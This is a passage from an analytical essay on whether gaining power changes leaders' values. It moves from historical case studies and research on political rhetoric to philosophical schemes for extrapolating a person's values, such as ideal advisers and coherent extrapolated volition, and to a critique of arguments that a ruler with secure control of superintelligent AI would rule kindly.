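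| 7 | Fits them into a general framework | "Courts, elections and term limits all make rulers replaceable, so how much we need each one depends on the others." |

Suedfeld and Rank found that leaders whose writing went from simple to more complex were more likely to keep their positions after the revolution than those who went on writing simply. A revolutionary has to persuade people to take sides, which is easier with a simple message, while a government has to satisfy groups that want different things.

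We can't conclude from long-serving rulers alone that power makes people think in more complex ways, because studying only those rulers would exaggerate the change. Suppose 20 revolutionaries win, and half of them start to write in a more complex way. If eight of those ten are still in office a decade later, but only two of the other ten are, then 80% of the leaders still in office have changed, compared with 50% of all those who won.

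Complexity is also a poor guide to values. "A third term is our only hope, and everybody knows it" scores 1, just like its opposite in the table. Suedfeld and colleagues stress that complexity is morally neutral. The American abolitionists of the 1850s wrote about slavery more simply than the moderates who hoped to preserve the Union. In the 1930s Neville Chamberlain's policy towards Hitler was more complex than Winston Churchill's.

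A change in values may indirectly affect how complex a person's language is. People tend to write in more complex ways when two things they care about conflict, a pattern Philip Tetlock, one of Suedfeld's collaborators, has found among politicians in the United States and Britain. If the president once cared about both peaceful handovers and her reforms, and now cares only about the reforms, her speeches on term limits might become simpler. But stress also makes language simpler. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee's complexity scores averaged 4.60 around the battle of Antietam and 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, when he was running out of men and supplies. They recovered as soon as he decided to surrender the following spring. Simpler speeches alone therefore wouldn't show that the president's values had changed.

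Another difficulty is that leaders choose their words for effect. In 1981 Tetlock compared statements that twentieth-century American presidents made before and after taking office. Their statements were simple during the campaign, became much more complex soon after they took office, and became simpler again as they approached re-election. If presidents were gradually learning how complicated the world is, we would expect a slower rise in complexity and no fall. Tetlock therefore favoured impression management, the explanation that presidents adjust what they say to make the right impression. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that a new president may also be recovering from an exhausting campaign, or may suddenly have access to much better information. In Canada, however, members of the governing party spoke in more complex ways as an election approached but before anyone had called it.

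Comparing public speeches with private letters can help separate thinking from performance. If a leader simplifies only in public, the simplicity is probably for show. Of five such comparisons that Suedfeld and colleagues list, two found the difference that impression management predicts and three, including the study of revolutionaries, did not. That is mildly reassuring, but leaders who expect historians to read their letters may be performing in those too. The research also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. According to *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians*, most of the early studies using the measure were by Suedfeld, his students or both.

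Scoring leaders' motives would come closer to scoring their values. Researchers do this by counting how often a leader's texts refer to goals such as having an impact on other people, achieving something excellent, or being liked. *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, from UBC, lists a project that applies this method to Simón Bolívar and other liberators of South America before, during and after their wars. It lists another on Václav Havel, the playwright who became president of Czechoslovakia and then of the Czech Republic. Even this method measures what leaders talk about, and a president has to talk about power a great deal. A better test would give a leader's undated private letters to readers who don't know what happened to the leader later, and ask them whether the writer treats a peaceful handover of power as good in itself or as a means to something else.

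### How many leaders try to stay

The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and her colleagues (2020) studied presidents around the world since 2000 who had reached the end of their last permitted term. At least a third tried to stay in office. About a third of those attempts failed, usually because of popular resistance and seldom because a court stopped them.

In 2021 the Africa Center for Strategic Studies counted 13 African countries where leaders had evaded or weakened term limits since 2015. In July 2025 El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits, which allows President Nayib Bukele to run as often as he likes.

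These counts are much better evidence than a list of famous tyrants, because they include the presidents who left office. But they measure conduct rather than values. Some of the 60 who leave wanted to stay but knew they would fail, so not all of them resisted temptation. Some of the 30 who try to stay may be afraid of what happens if they leave. The political scientist Alexander Baturo found that presidents are more likely to try to stay where office is more lucrative and where leaving it is more dangerous. That favours the explanation that staying in power demanded such conduct, although a lucrative office may also attract greedier people.

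Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey illustrates the difficulty. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) describes how he rose from selling sesame bread on Istanbul's waterfront to become mayor, then prime minister. As prime minister he abolished the death penalty, strengthened protections for free speech and tried to end the conflict with the Kurdish minority. When he could not run for another term, he ran for president and won. After corruption charges in 2013 and a coup attempt in 2016, his government jailed journalists, prosecutors and generals. In April 2017, voters narrowly approved a constitution that could keep him in office until 2029.

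The timing points to fear, since he had real enemies and might have faced prosecution out of office. But a remark widely attributed to him from the 1990s compares democracy to a tram that you ride until you reach your stop. If he said it and meant it, he held these values all along. Evidence of how he treated harmless critics when he felt safest would help decide between the two explanations, because fear would not account for much of any cruelty to them.

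### Three leaders who stayed

People usually tell stories like Erdoğan's because of how they turned out. Suppose 40 rebels promise to give up power, ten of them win, and four of the ten break the promise. A book about only those four would make it look as if winning ruins people, although six of the ten kept their word. Nobody knows what the 30 who lost would have done if they had won. The following cases have the same bias, so they are more useful for showing what evidence would separate the explanations than for showing how common each one is.

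**Yoweri Museveni** took power in Uganda in January 1986 after a guerrilla war. That year he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Uganda's 1995 constitution limited presidents to two terms, and in his manifesto for the 2001 election Museveni said he was standing for the last time. Parliament removed the term limit in 2005 and the age limit for presidents in 2017, and he was still president forty years after he took power. He has since said he meant leaders who overstay without winning elections.

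If that is what he meant, his values may not have changed at all. The manifesto is harder to reconcile with unchanged values, because it concerned his own next term and he wrote it after 15 years in power. It is also evidence against the idea that, as soon as his position was secure, he turned against handing over power. Habit, fear of his successors and a growing belief that Uganda needs him could all explain why he stayed. Private letters from around 2003, when he had to decide whether to keep the promise, would be more informative than anything he said in 1986.

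**Robert Mugabe** won Zimbabwe's first election after white minority rule, and at independence in April 1980 he told the country that "the wrongs of the past must now stand forgiven and forgotten." From 1983 a special army brigade killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where his main rival drew most of his support. Mugabe ruled until the army removed him in 2017.

The dates count against explaining this as corruption by power. Mugabe arranged for North Korea to train the brigade in October 1980, six months after independence. In a 1976 broadcast, while still a guerrilla leader, he had said that the gun which produces the vote should remain its "security officer". So he had probably always been willing to use force against opponents who won votes, and the speech about forgiveness, which he addressed largely to worried whites, did not cover them. The real violence he faced from armed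 dissidents gives some support to the explanation that he acted out of insecurity, but the killing was far out of proportion to the threat. Orders or minutes from late 1980 stating the brigade's purpose would help to settle the question.

In July 1945 the educator Huang Yanpei asked **Mao Zedong** how the Communists would avoid the decay that had ruined every Chinese dynasty. Mao replied that they had found the answer in democracy, because a government cannot grow slack if the people supervise it. In 1957 he invited criticism of the party and then punished hundreds of thousands of people as rightists. Two years later his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, which was causing a catastrophic famine. Mao dismissed Peng and continued the campaign.

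Mao's case shows how hard it can be to find evidence of what a leader valued before he had power. By 1945 he had already governed millions of people in the areas the Communists held, and he had presided over purges there in which party members tortured one another into false confessions. His talk with Huang therefore records what an already powerful man said to a visitor whose support he wanted. Peng's letter also limits how much we can blame misinformation. Officials did send Mao false harvest figures, as Ryazan's officials did to Khrushchev, but when Peng told him the truth, Mao punished him. If power changed Mao, most of the change probably happened before 1945, and his private writings from the 1920s would be the place to look for evidence of it.

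### A revolutionary who lost power again

Suedfeld and colleagues noted in 2003 that no study had yet tracked how leaders' thinking changes when they lose power. Leon Trotsky's life provides some evidence, because he wrote constantly before, during and after his time in government.

In 1904 Leon Trotsky warned that Lenin's way of organising the party would end with a single dictator taking the place of its central committee. By 1920 Trotsky was one of the most powerful men in Soviet Russia and was defending terror and compulsory labour in print. The next year, as head of the army, he helped crush a rebellion by sailors at Kronstadt who demanded free elections to the soviets, or workers' councils. Stalin later forced him out of power, and in 1936, in exile, he called for more than one party to compete in the soviets.

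Trotsky had obvious reasons to want democracy once he stood to benefit from it, and in 1938 he was still defending what the government had done at Kronstadt. If exile had simply restored the values he held in 1904, we would expect some regret. His defence of Kronstadt fits better with habit and rationalisation, which should leave lasting changes, than with values that varied with his power or restraint that weakened when he had power and returned when he lost it.

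### Two who left

George Washington commanded the army that won American independence. In March 1783 many of his officers were angry that Congress had not paid them, and an anonymous letter urged them to defy it. Washington gathered them at Newburgh, New York, and talked them out of it. Elazar's *Contrasting Models of Revolutionary Leadership* presents this as the clearest expression of the standard for American revolutionary leaders. Washington gave up his command that December, and he left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, although no law required him to leave.

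Washington's conduct matches what he said at the start. In June 1775, on his way to take command, he assured New York's legislators that in becoming soldiers he and his officers "did not lay aside the Citizen". The simplest reading is that he valued civilian rule before, during and after he had power. A more cynical reading is that he gave up power for his reputation. He was also tired, had a comfortable estate to go home to, and did not fear prosecution.

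Washington also held a kind of power that he did not give up. He enslaved people at Mount Vernon throughout his adult life, and as president he tried to recover Ona Judge, a young woman who had escaped from his household. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death. Congress, the press and his fellow officers could have resisted him if he had tried to become a military dictator, but the people he enslaved could do little except run away. Leopold II's rule in Belgium and the Congo shows a similar contrast, and racism is an obvious part of the explanation in both cases. Still, Washington's conduct in public office gives an incomplete picture of how he behaved when nobody could stop him.

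Nelson Mandela told the court at his trial in April 1964, "I have fought against white domination, and I have fought against black domination." He spent 27 years in prison and became South Africa's president in 1994. He sought reconciliation with the people who had imprisoned him, and left office in 1999 after one term, although the constitution allowed him two.

Mandela faced a possible death sentence when he made that statement, so he had little to gain by insincerity, although he was also speaking to supporters and the foreign press. His words are therefore better evidence than Mugabe's in 1980. Mandela's age weakens the comparison, because he was nearly 76 when he took office and 80 when he left, and a man of 45 gives up far more by leaving. Mandela and Washington both show that a leader can win and still keep the ideals he professed beforehand. Their public conduct can't show whether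 power had no effect on them or had an effect they resisted, though private diaries might.

Despite these individual differences, character doesn't decide everything. *Psychological perspective on the puzzle of revolution* observes that after the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions people renamed streets and cities and adopted new forms of dress and speech, but relations between leaders and followers changed little. The new rulers differed from the old ones in class, beliefs and upbringing. If such different people ruled in similar ways, the job must account for some of what they did, although revolutions may also select for people who like to give orders.

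### Founders who want control

Company founders are easier to study than revolutionaries because there are thousands of them and investors keep records. Noam Wasserman, who studied founders at Harvard Business School, argues that they usually have to choose between getting rich and keeping control of their company. A company needs money and experienced managers to grow quickly, and the investors who supply these want board seats and often a different chief executive. In a sample of 212 American start-ups he described in 2008, half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company was three years old.

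In a 2017 study of more than 6,000 start-ups, Wasserman found that companies were worth about a fifth less for each kind of control the founder kept, either the chief executive's job or control of the board. Suppose a founder owns half of a company that would be worth $10 million under another chief executive. If keeping the job lowers the company's value to $8 million, it costs her $1 million.

A founder who keeps control of a less valuable company may value control for its own sake, and may have done so before she had much power. Or she may believe that the company will do better under her in the long run, or that a new chief executive would abandon its mission. Keeping control may not have lowered the company's value, because investors may let founders keep control of companies that they consider unpromising. Wasserman's work shows that many founders have to decide whether to keep control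 while the company is still small. Their decisions then can serve as a baseline for judging them later.

The online essay *Don't go bankrupt, don't go rogue* describes a different trade-off, between power and value drift, which it defines as a change in a person's goals over time. In its toy model, the worth of a person's future power to the person they are now can be written as *kg*. Here *k* is their future power as a multiple of their present power, and *g* is how far they will use it for their present goals, from 1 (fully in favour) to −1 (fully against). Staying as they are is worth 1. Having four times the power but using it 25% against their present goals (*g* = −0.25) is worth −1, which is worse than having no power at all.

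The essay suggests asking whether a person's earlier self would endorse who they became. This is a useful test of whether somebody has drifted, but it doesn't show whether the drift was a mistake, because the earlier self may have been ignorant. The essay mentions Bill Gates, who moved from building Microsoft to philanthropy, as someone whose change was not obviously bad. The multiplication also scores every outcome by the person's current values and gives no weight to what they would want later.

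### The OpenAI emails

The founders of OpenAI wrote down their fears about one another's hunger for power, which founders seldom do. They set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop, for everyone's benefit, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. In 2017 they decided they needed far more money and began negotiating over a company that could take investment.

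In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, Sutskever wrote, but had shown in the negotiations that it was extremely important to him. Sutskever added that they had started OpenAI partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, and that Musk himself worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing.

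OpenAI says that Musk demanded majority ownership, control of the board and the top job, left when the others refused, and later sued to hold back a competitor. Musk had written that he would have control at first but that this would change quickly. He says that Altman and Brockman took his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business that made them rich. He sued in 2024, and in January 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the case should go to a jury. The lawsuit is about promises, money and deadlines, so a verdict would not show whose values had changed.

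The emails are unusual evidence about power because the founders wrote them before anybody had AGI to control. If Musk wanted absolute control in 2017, either the prospect of power brought out the desire or he had it all along. But he was already a billionaire running two large companies, so 2017 can't serve as a baseline from before he had power, just as 1945 can't for Mao. He may also have wanted control because he trusted Hassabis less than himself. Everyone in the exchange seems to have found it easier to imagine somebody else becoming a dictator than themselves. Yudkowsky's evolutionary account predicts this pattern, but ordinary overconfidence would also produce it.

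Altman's case is a clearer before-and-after comparison. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that OpenAI's board could fire him and that this was important. In November the board fired him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back as chief executive and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

Altman may have meant what he said in June. What happened next fits Michels's account, because the board had the right to dismiss its leader but found that it could not do without him. The employees had their own reasons for wanting him back, including a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich. We would need to know what Altman said and did in private during those five days, and whether he would have gone quietly if nobody had threatened to follow him, to tell whether his own attitude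 to being fired had changed.

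## How extrapolation schemes handle a person whom power would change

Even a complete record of a leader's thoughts before and after gaining power wouldn't show what the leader would want on reflection. For that we need a rule for extrapolating the leader's values. Philosophers proposed such rules long before anyone thought of giving one to an AI, mostly to explain what makes something good for a person or what gives a person a reason to act.

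### Full information and ideal advisers

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed that a person's good is what they would desire if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Later philosophers changed these conditions. Richard Brandt looked for desires that survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. According to *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), David Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

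In the simplest version of this idea, a person's good is whatever their fully informed self would want for itself. This implies that going to the library is never good for anyone, because somebody who knows everything never wants to look anything up (Robertson 2003, *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*). Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the fully informed self would want the actual person to want, given the actual person's situation. The improved self then acts as an ideal adviser, who understands the ignorant person's needs without sharing them. Michael Smith's theory of reasons for action similarly asks what a fully rational version of a person would desire that the actual person do (Hills 2008, *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*).

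An idealised version of the president who promised to serve two terms knows everything, so she has no use for independent inspectors herself. But when she advises the real president, she recommends keeping the inspectors because she knows that ministers can deceive the real president. If she also foresees that leaving office will get harder every year, she may recommend a term limit that nobody can repeal.

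But this assumes that the adviser still wants the real president to leave. If eight years in office have changed what the president cares about, and idealising her only adds knowledge, the adviser may instead recommend dismissing the judges who stand in the way of a third term. Railton's version specifies whose situation the advice is for, but not whether the adviser has the values she held as a candidate or the ones she holds as president.

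If Smith is right, the change in a person's desires may not matter. He thinks full rationality includes making one's desires systematically justifiable, and that what it requires of people therefore doesn't depend on the desires they started with. The candidate and the president would agree once both were fully rational. Hills denies that rational deliberation requires this kind of justification, and without that requirement a perfectly consistent president could go on wanting to rule.

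### The clauses of CEV

CEV draws on all of humanity, but it starts from individual minds. Yudkowsky imagines modelling each person in as much detail as necessary, giving them new knowledge, and seeing what they would think after a year of reflection or fifty years of growing up. Each clause of his formula has a different effect on a person whose values shift with power.

If the president "knew more", she would find out that her ministers had lied to her. The clause might also expose a contradiction in her attitudes. Yudkowsky describes a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. The president has a similar contradiction if she won't discuss whether the country could manage without her, but would be furious to learn that her ministers had invented the danger. More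 knowledge won't change the mind of a president who has the facts right and prefers to rule.

"Thought faster" covers thinking better as well as longer. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. Similarly, the president might find a way to protect her reforms and still go home. But the clause covers only how much she thinks, and where she does it matters too. A year of reflection in the presidential palace, among people who need her to stay, might only give her better excuses for staying, while a year in a rented flat might not.

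The clause "were more the people we wished we were" keeps Fred's hatred of Steve from counting. Fred already believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky adds that this hope would grow stronger as Fred matured, even after he gave up the myth that inspired it.

Yudkowsky also predicts how Fred would feel if he hated Steve less. This is a kind of experiment: we weaken a desire and see whether the person misses it. For the president, the result could depend on which desire we weaken. She may be horrified that she signed the amendment if we weaken her love of command, but glad to be rid of a scruple if we weaken her attachment to peaceful handovers. So we need another way to choose which desire to weaken, and in Fred's case we can use his own beliefs and hopes. A president who is ashamed of enjoying power is like Fred. But if she admires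 strong leaders and wishes her old promise troubled her less, this clause would make her more willing to break it.

Yudkowsky accepts that the standard has to come from the person. He argues that an extrapolation has to begin with the definition of wisdom someone would choose if they knew more and thought faster, not with one they would adopt only after becoming wiser. The resulting, wiser self can then improve on that definition. Similarly, under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the extrapolation first checks whether the person wants a particular desire to count at all. If power has changed someone, the definition they would choose and the desires they want to count may depend on whether we start with the person before or after the change.

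The clause "grown up farther together" is probably the most useful one for dealing with power. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. He wants to include other people's influence, partly because it can make us nicer. Someone alone in a cell never has to explain a decision, and in the experiment by Rus, powerful leaders took less for themselves when they expected to explain their decisions. But if a scheme extrapolates only one ruler, someone has to choose the people she is imagined growing up with. A president who grows up among people who can contradict her and walk away will probably turn out differently from one who grows up among courtiers. The word "together" suggests the first kind of company but doesn't require it.

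CEV has a further safeguard, because it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes support one another. Yudkowsky points out that the wishes of groups who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Ambitions to rule the world should mostly cancel out too, because everyone who has one is a rival to the others.

If feeling powerful changed everyone in the same direction, however, their wishes might reinforce one another. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of people would remain selfish even after extrapolation. This majority might agree to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, since they would lose nothing by it. He thinks this could happen but refuses to build in a rule against it, because in his view programmers who fix the outcome in advance are taking over the world. He would consider appointing a "Last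 Judge", who could look at the result and switch the system off but could not change the result.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict one another. For example, someone might not want a banana if they had one but complain if they were without one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

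Suppose an AI extrapolates the president's values 1,000 times, with small differences in what she reads first and whom she talks to. If she hands over power in 550 runs and stays in the rest, the spread is large. If she would regret leaving and despise herself for staying, her wishes are muddled. The distance is short if she would agree to leave as soon as someone explained the reasons. It is medium if she would need years of education and argument before leaving seemed obviously right, and long if she couldn't understand the reasons at all. Yudkowsky counts Fred's case as medium distance.

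These measures could miss a change that power causes. Suppose the candidate hands over power in 990 of 1,000 runs, and the president stays in 990 of 1,000. Neither extrapolation has much spread, and each woman might readily agree with her own result. An AI that started only from the president would be very confident that she wants a third term. If it also varied how much power she had, it would find that she stays in anywhere from 1% to 99% of runs. Yudkowsky thinks a young AI should stop when it finds this much uncertainty rather than guess, but it can find the uncertainty only if somebody has told it to vary her power.

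Yudkowsky also suggests that an extrapolation should require more agreement to steer the world into a narrow range of futures than to rule a narrow range out. A third term for one particular woman is a narrow target, so it would need more support than preventing it would. This would favour caution when a person's possible selves disagree. Later in the same paper, though, he decides that these rules are better suited to a society people might choose to live in than to the process of choosing one, and that the first version of CEV might leave them out.

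### The conditional fallacy

Many extrapolation schemes rely on a test of the following form:

A person values *x* if and only if they would choose *x* in condition *C*.

Putting someone in condition *C* can change the thing we are trying to measure. Philosophers call the mistake of overlooking this the conditional fallacy. In 1978 Robert Shope found it in many areas of philosophy, and in 1999 Robert Johnson discussed it in connection with reasons for action.

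Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives the example of Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and has an excellent reason to call an old friend, but whom any conversation exhausts for weeks. If we test her reasons by asking what she would want after talking with an ideal adviser, the answer is that she would want to be left alone, because that conversation would have exhausted her. Kate Manne, whose theory Hyun is criticising, had suggested that similar problems might disappear if the conversation were short enough. Hyun replies that even the shortest conversation would exhaust Ms. Introvert.

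Suppose *C* gives the reformer unlimited mental capacity, so that she can outwit anyone who tries to remove her. As a candidate she would leave office on time. But if feeling that nobody can remove her strengthens her desire for command enough, her idealised self will prefer to stay. By this test she then values staying in power, even though her idealised self has that preference only because of the capacity the test gave her.

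We don't know whether great intelligence would affect someone the way high office might. Asking people to remember having power often has little effect on their behaviour, and the same may be true of imagining it. But an accurate model of someone who can outthink every rival would have to include any effect that ability has on them.

The adviser version avoids some of these problems. Ms. Introvert's ideal adviser may not want more company herself but still tell Ms. Introvert to call her friend. This works because idealising Ms. Introvert changed what she needed but left her concern for her own happiness intact. If idealising the president makes her care more about command, her adviser's recommendations will change too. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the adviser model against objections from Sobel and Johnson, arguing that the advice is closely tied to the actual person's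 psychology. That is reassuring when idealising someone leaves their psychology mostly intact, but less so when it gives them a new attitude to power.

### Whether one adviser can compare every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that full-information theories are unworkable. In one of his examples, you try to compare all the first kisses you might have had. You would need to know what each was like, but after the first few you could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. The order of experiences matters because some prevent a person from having others in the same way.

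The order in which someone experiences power and private life seems likely to affect how each feels to her. After thirty years in office, a president can't find out how private life feels to someone who has never given orders. If she experiences private life first, she comes to office with habits that a lifelong ruler wouldn't have. She might therefore prefer ruling if she tried the two lives in one order and private life if she tried them in the other.

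One of two objections that Connie Rosati raised in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review, is that a person may not care about the same things as her ideal adviser. A tactless woman's adviser, for example, needs empathy to understand how much she hurts her friends. The woman may lack that empathy, and may then see no reason to care what such an adviser wants for her. Similarly, an adviser who fully understood what the president's prisoners were suffering might tell her to free them, and the president could reply that the advice came from a kinder woman than she is.

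Rosati argues that no single adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate insensitivity, because each requires a different kind of person. An adviser flexible enough to appreciate both would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. This is especially a problem when an adviser must compare a life in power with a life without it, if power changes how sympathetic people are.

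Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also suggests requiring the adviser to know everything the actual person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her, so a full-information theory can take account of the kind of person she wants to be. This helps if the president still hopes to become more sympathetic, but not if she has given up that ideal.

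CEV can handle this problem differently, by extrapolating people along many paths and acting only where the results agree, so it doesn't need to find one perfect viewpoint. But it may then give little guidance on questions where experience of power changes people's views.

It is also unclear which experiences the idealised self should have. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The book contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and she would be glad afterwards to have read it. Either her idealised self reads the book and becomes an egoist, or it misses something that would have persuaded her. Experiencing absolute power might be like reading this novel. If being fully informed requires the president to know what absolute power is like, finding out may make her unwilling to give it up.

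### Why idealise at all

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks a person's desires determine what is good for her should want to improve those desires first. He compared this to checking a watch. We keep the battery charged because the watch could otherwise show the wrong time, which would be impossible if its reading determined the time. Similarly, Enoch argued, improving someone's desires makes sense if it helps her discover an independent truth about what is good for her, but the theories he was criticising deny that there is one.

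Sobel replies that a misinformed desire is, in a sense, not really for its object. A woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage as she imagines it. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have the taster clean her palate between flavours, check that she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These precautions make sense even if nobody has decided in advance which flavour should win.

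*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* is Enoch's answer to Sobel's reply. Enoch had already conceded that his objection doesn't defeat philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. The objection also has less force against CEV, because Yudkowsky presents CEV as a fair way to act on humanity's behalf and says that its results would have no moral authority.

Sobel's defence supports giving the president accurate information. But if she already knows exactly what a third term would be like and still wants it, the defence gives no reason to prefer the values she had as a candidate. In the ice cream test, keeping the taster equally hungry throughout makes the comparison fair, but somebody still has to decide how hungry she should be, because a starving person may choose differently from one who has just eaten. If power affects people in a similar way, a fair test would hold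 the president's power steady while she compared her options, and we would still have to decide how much power to give her, which Sobel's defence leaves open.

The philosopher Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how idealisation can play different roles in such theories. Correcting the president's mistakes seems to be a different task from choosing between her values and the candidate's, so a good reason for doing the first may not justify the second.

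Carlsmith mainly argues that choosing how to idealise someone is a value judgement. People don't have a fixed list of goals in their brains that we could leave unchanged while adding knowledge. On the theories he discusses, whatever the process produces counts as the person's true values, so we can't judge the process by whether it preserved them.

He considers three ways to choose the process. One is to use a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, such as giving the person all the facts. But the facts alone don't settle whether she should give more weight to one desire or another, or judge with empathy or with detachment. Another is to let the person choose, but she may be as torn about this as about everything else. Relying on what she wishes she wanted also gives that wish priority over her other desires, which needs justification. The third is to let her idealised self choose,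 but this is circular, like asking a group to use the best voting system to pick a voting system. It also isn't enough for the idealised self to approve of the process that produced it, since a brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing.

Suppose we extrapolate the president's values twice, once from when she is in office and once from when she is in private life. The first extrapolated version of her might think that only experienced rulers understand politics, while the second might think that power had clouded her judgement, and each would approve of the process that produced her.

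Different idealisation procedures may agree about a lot. Carlsmith thinks, for example, that few of anyone's possible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. He doesn't conclude that idealisation is useless, and he thinks a person can choose how much authority to give to what her hypothetical selves would say. In the president's case, she or somebody else has to use their current values to decide how much to trust the version of her that has great power.

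The approach Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose in *Position* would avoid most of this problem. They object that CEV still defines the right answer by what people would want, so it requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would instead train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to people's values inside those limits. Such an AI would refuse to fabricate evidence against the president's critics, whichever version of her asked. It is less clear whether it would help her draft the amendment, because Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness as rules that apply predictably and impersonally, and a constitutional change can follow every procedure and still benefit one person.

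### How much power the idealised self has

We can split the context *c* from which a person judges into what they know (*k*), how well they reason (*t*) and how much power they believe they have (*p*). The value they put on outcome *x* is then

*v*(*x* | *k*, *t*, *p*).

Full-information and ideal-adviser theories imagine a person with better knowledge, and many of them also improve the person's thinking. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) improves both, along with the person's character and upbringing. These schemes seldom specify how much power the idealized person has. This omission matters only if people's values depend on their power, in which case a scheme gives no definite answer until someone chooses how much power to assume.

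Keeping *p* at the person's current level doesn't solve the problem, because the candidate and the president have different amounts of it. Improving *k* can also change *p*, since a fully informed person would know what will happen to her answer. If she "knew more" in CEV for all of humanity, she would know that she has almost no power, because she is one of about eight billion people and her wishes matter only where enough others share them. In a scheme that serves her alone, she would know that a very capable system will carry out whatever she decides, which gives her enormous power.

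A designer could hide this from her, but then she would be deciding without knowing the consequences of her answer, and extrapolation should remove that kind of ignorance. The designer could instead tell her the truth and ask her to answer as she would if she had to live under the result as an ordinary citizen. That would give the candidate's values more weight than the president's, and the designer would need a reason to prefer them.

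## Whether secure power would improve a ruler's values

Suppose a superintelligent AI will carry out a president's wishes for as long as she lives, and nobody can take it from her. She no longer needs generals or voters, or has reason to fear prison. Two online essays from 2026 argue that a ruler in this position would probably use the power well. One is *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, published in April by Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, goes further in the other, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. He thinks competing for power makes people worse, but holding it securely "purifies" them.

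Taken together, their argument has roughly five steps:

- The climb to power selects mainly for competence, so rulers' underlying values are only somewhat worse than average.
- Rulers are cruel mostly because they need to keep power, want scarce resources or believe false things.
- Secure power and a truthful AI remove these causes, and over time make the ruler kinder.
- Sooner or later the ruler thinks hard about what to do with the world.
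- Hard thinking leaves most people wishing others well, and even weak goodwill is enough when generosity costs almost nothing.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler at 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%, which leaves almost no probability for a merely disappointing one. He stresses that he is very unsure and admits that no historical case tests his view, because every past ruler had rivals to fear and none could prevent their own death.

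To be 90% confident in a conclusion that needs five independent steps, one has to be about 98% confident in each (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). The argument may not need all five, since a kind ruler could do well without much reflection, but modest doubts about several steps add up quickly.

### How much of the climb selects for competence

Habryka guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. He reasons that becoming ruler of Russia takes so much competence that little room remains to select for other traits.

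We can make this more precise by treating selection as a series of halvings. It takes about 27 to get from Russia's population of roughly 140 million down to one person. If three of those are for ruthlessness and the rest are for competence, the ruler comes from the most ruthless eighth of the population, which is close to Habryka's guess. If seven are for ruthlessness and twenty are for competence, he comes from the most ruthless 1%. So selection could be mostly for competence and still produce a very unusual ruler.

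The calculation also assumes that ruthlessness and competence are separate traits. One of Habryka's readers replied that reaching the top of a hierarchy takes skill at stopping rivals from joining forces, and that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a coup. The studies of who seeks public office in India and Denmark are relevant to this step, and they found weak selection in opposite directions. But they measured interest in ordinary government jobs, which don't require outmanoeuvring ruthless rivals.

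### Cruelty when there is nothing to gain

Habryka relies on the idea that rulers who depend on a few backers have to buy them off and crush rivals. He doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. He thinks Putin probably does love being admired, but that his admirers don't have to suffer for that.

Herd's main historical example is the last period of serfdom in Russia, which he says he knows about only from asking AI models. Nobles exploited their serfs for money, and freeing them would have cost the nobles a great deal. Sadism seems to have been fairly rare. A critic answered that most evil is like this, since most bad people hurt others for some small profit or pleasure and few do it when it leaves them worse off. Herd replied that a ruler whose AI can produce anything has no profit to make from exploiting people.

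Suppose a ruler helps other people whenever

*wB* > *C*,

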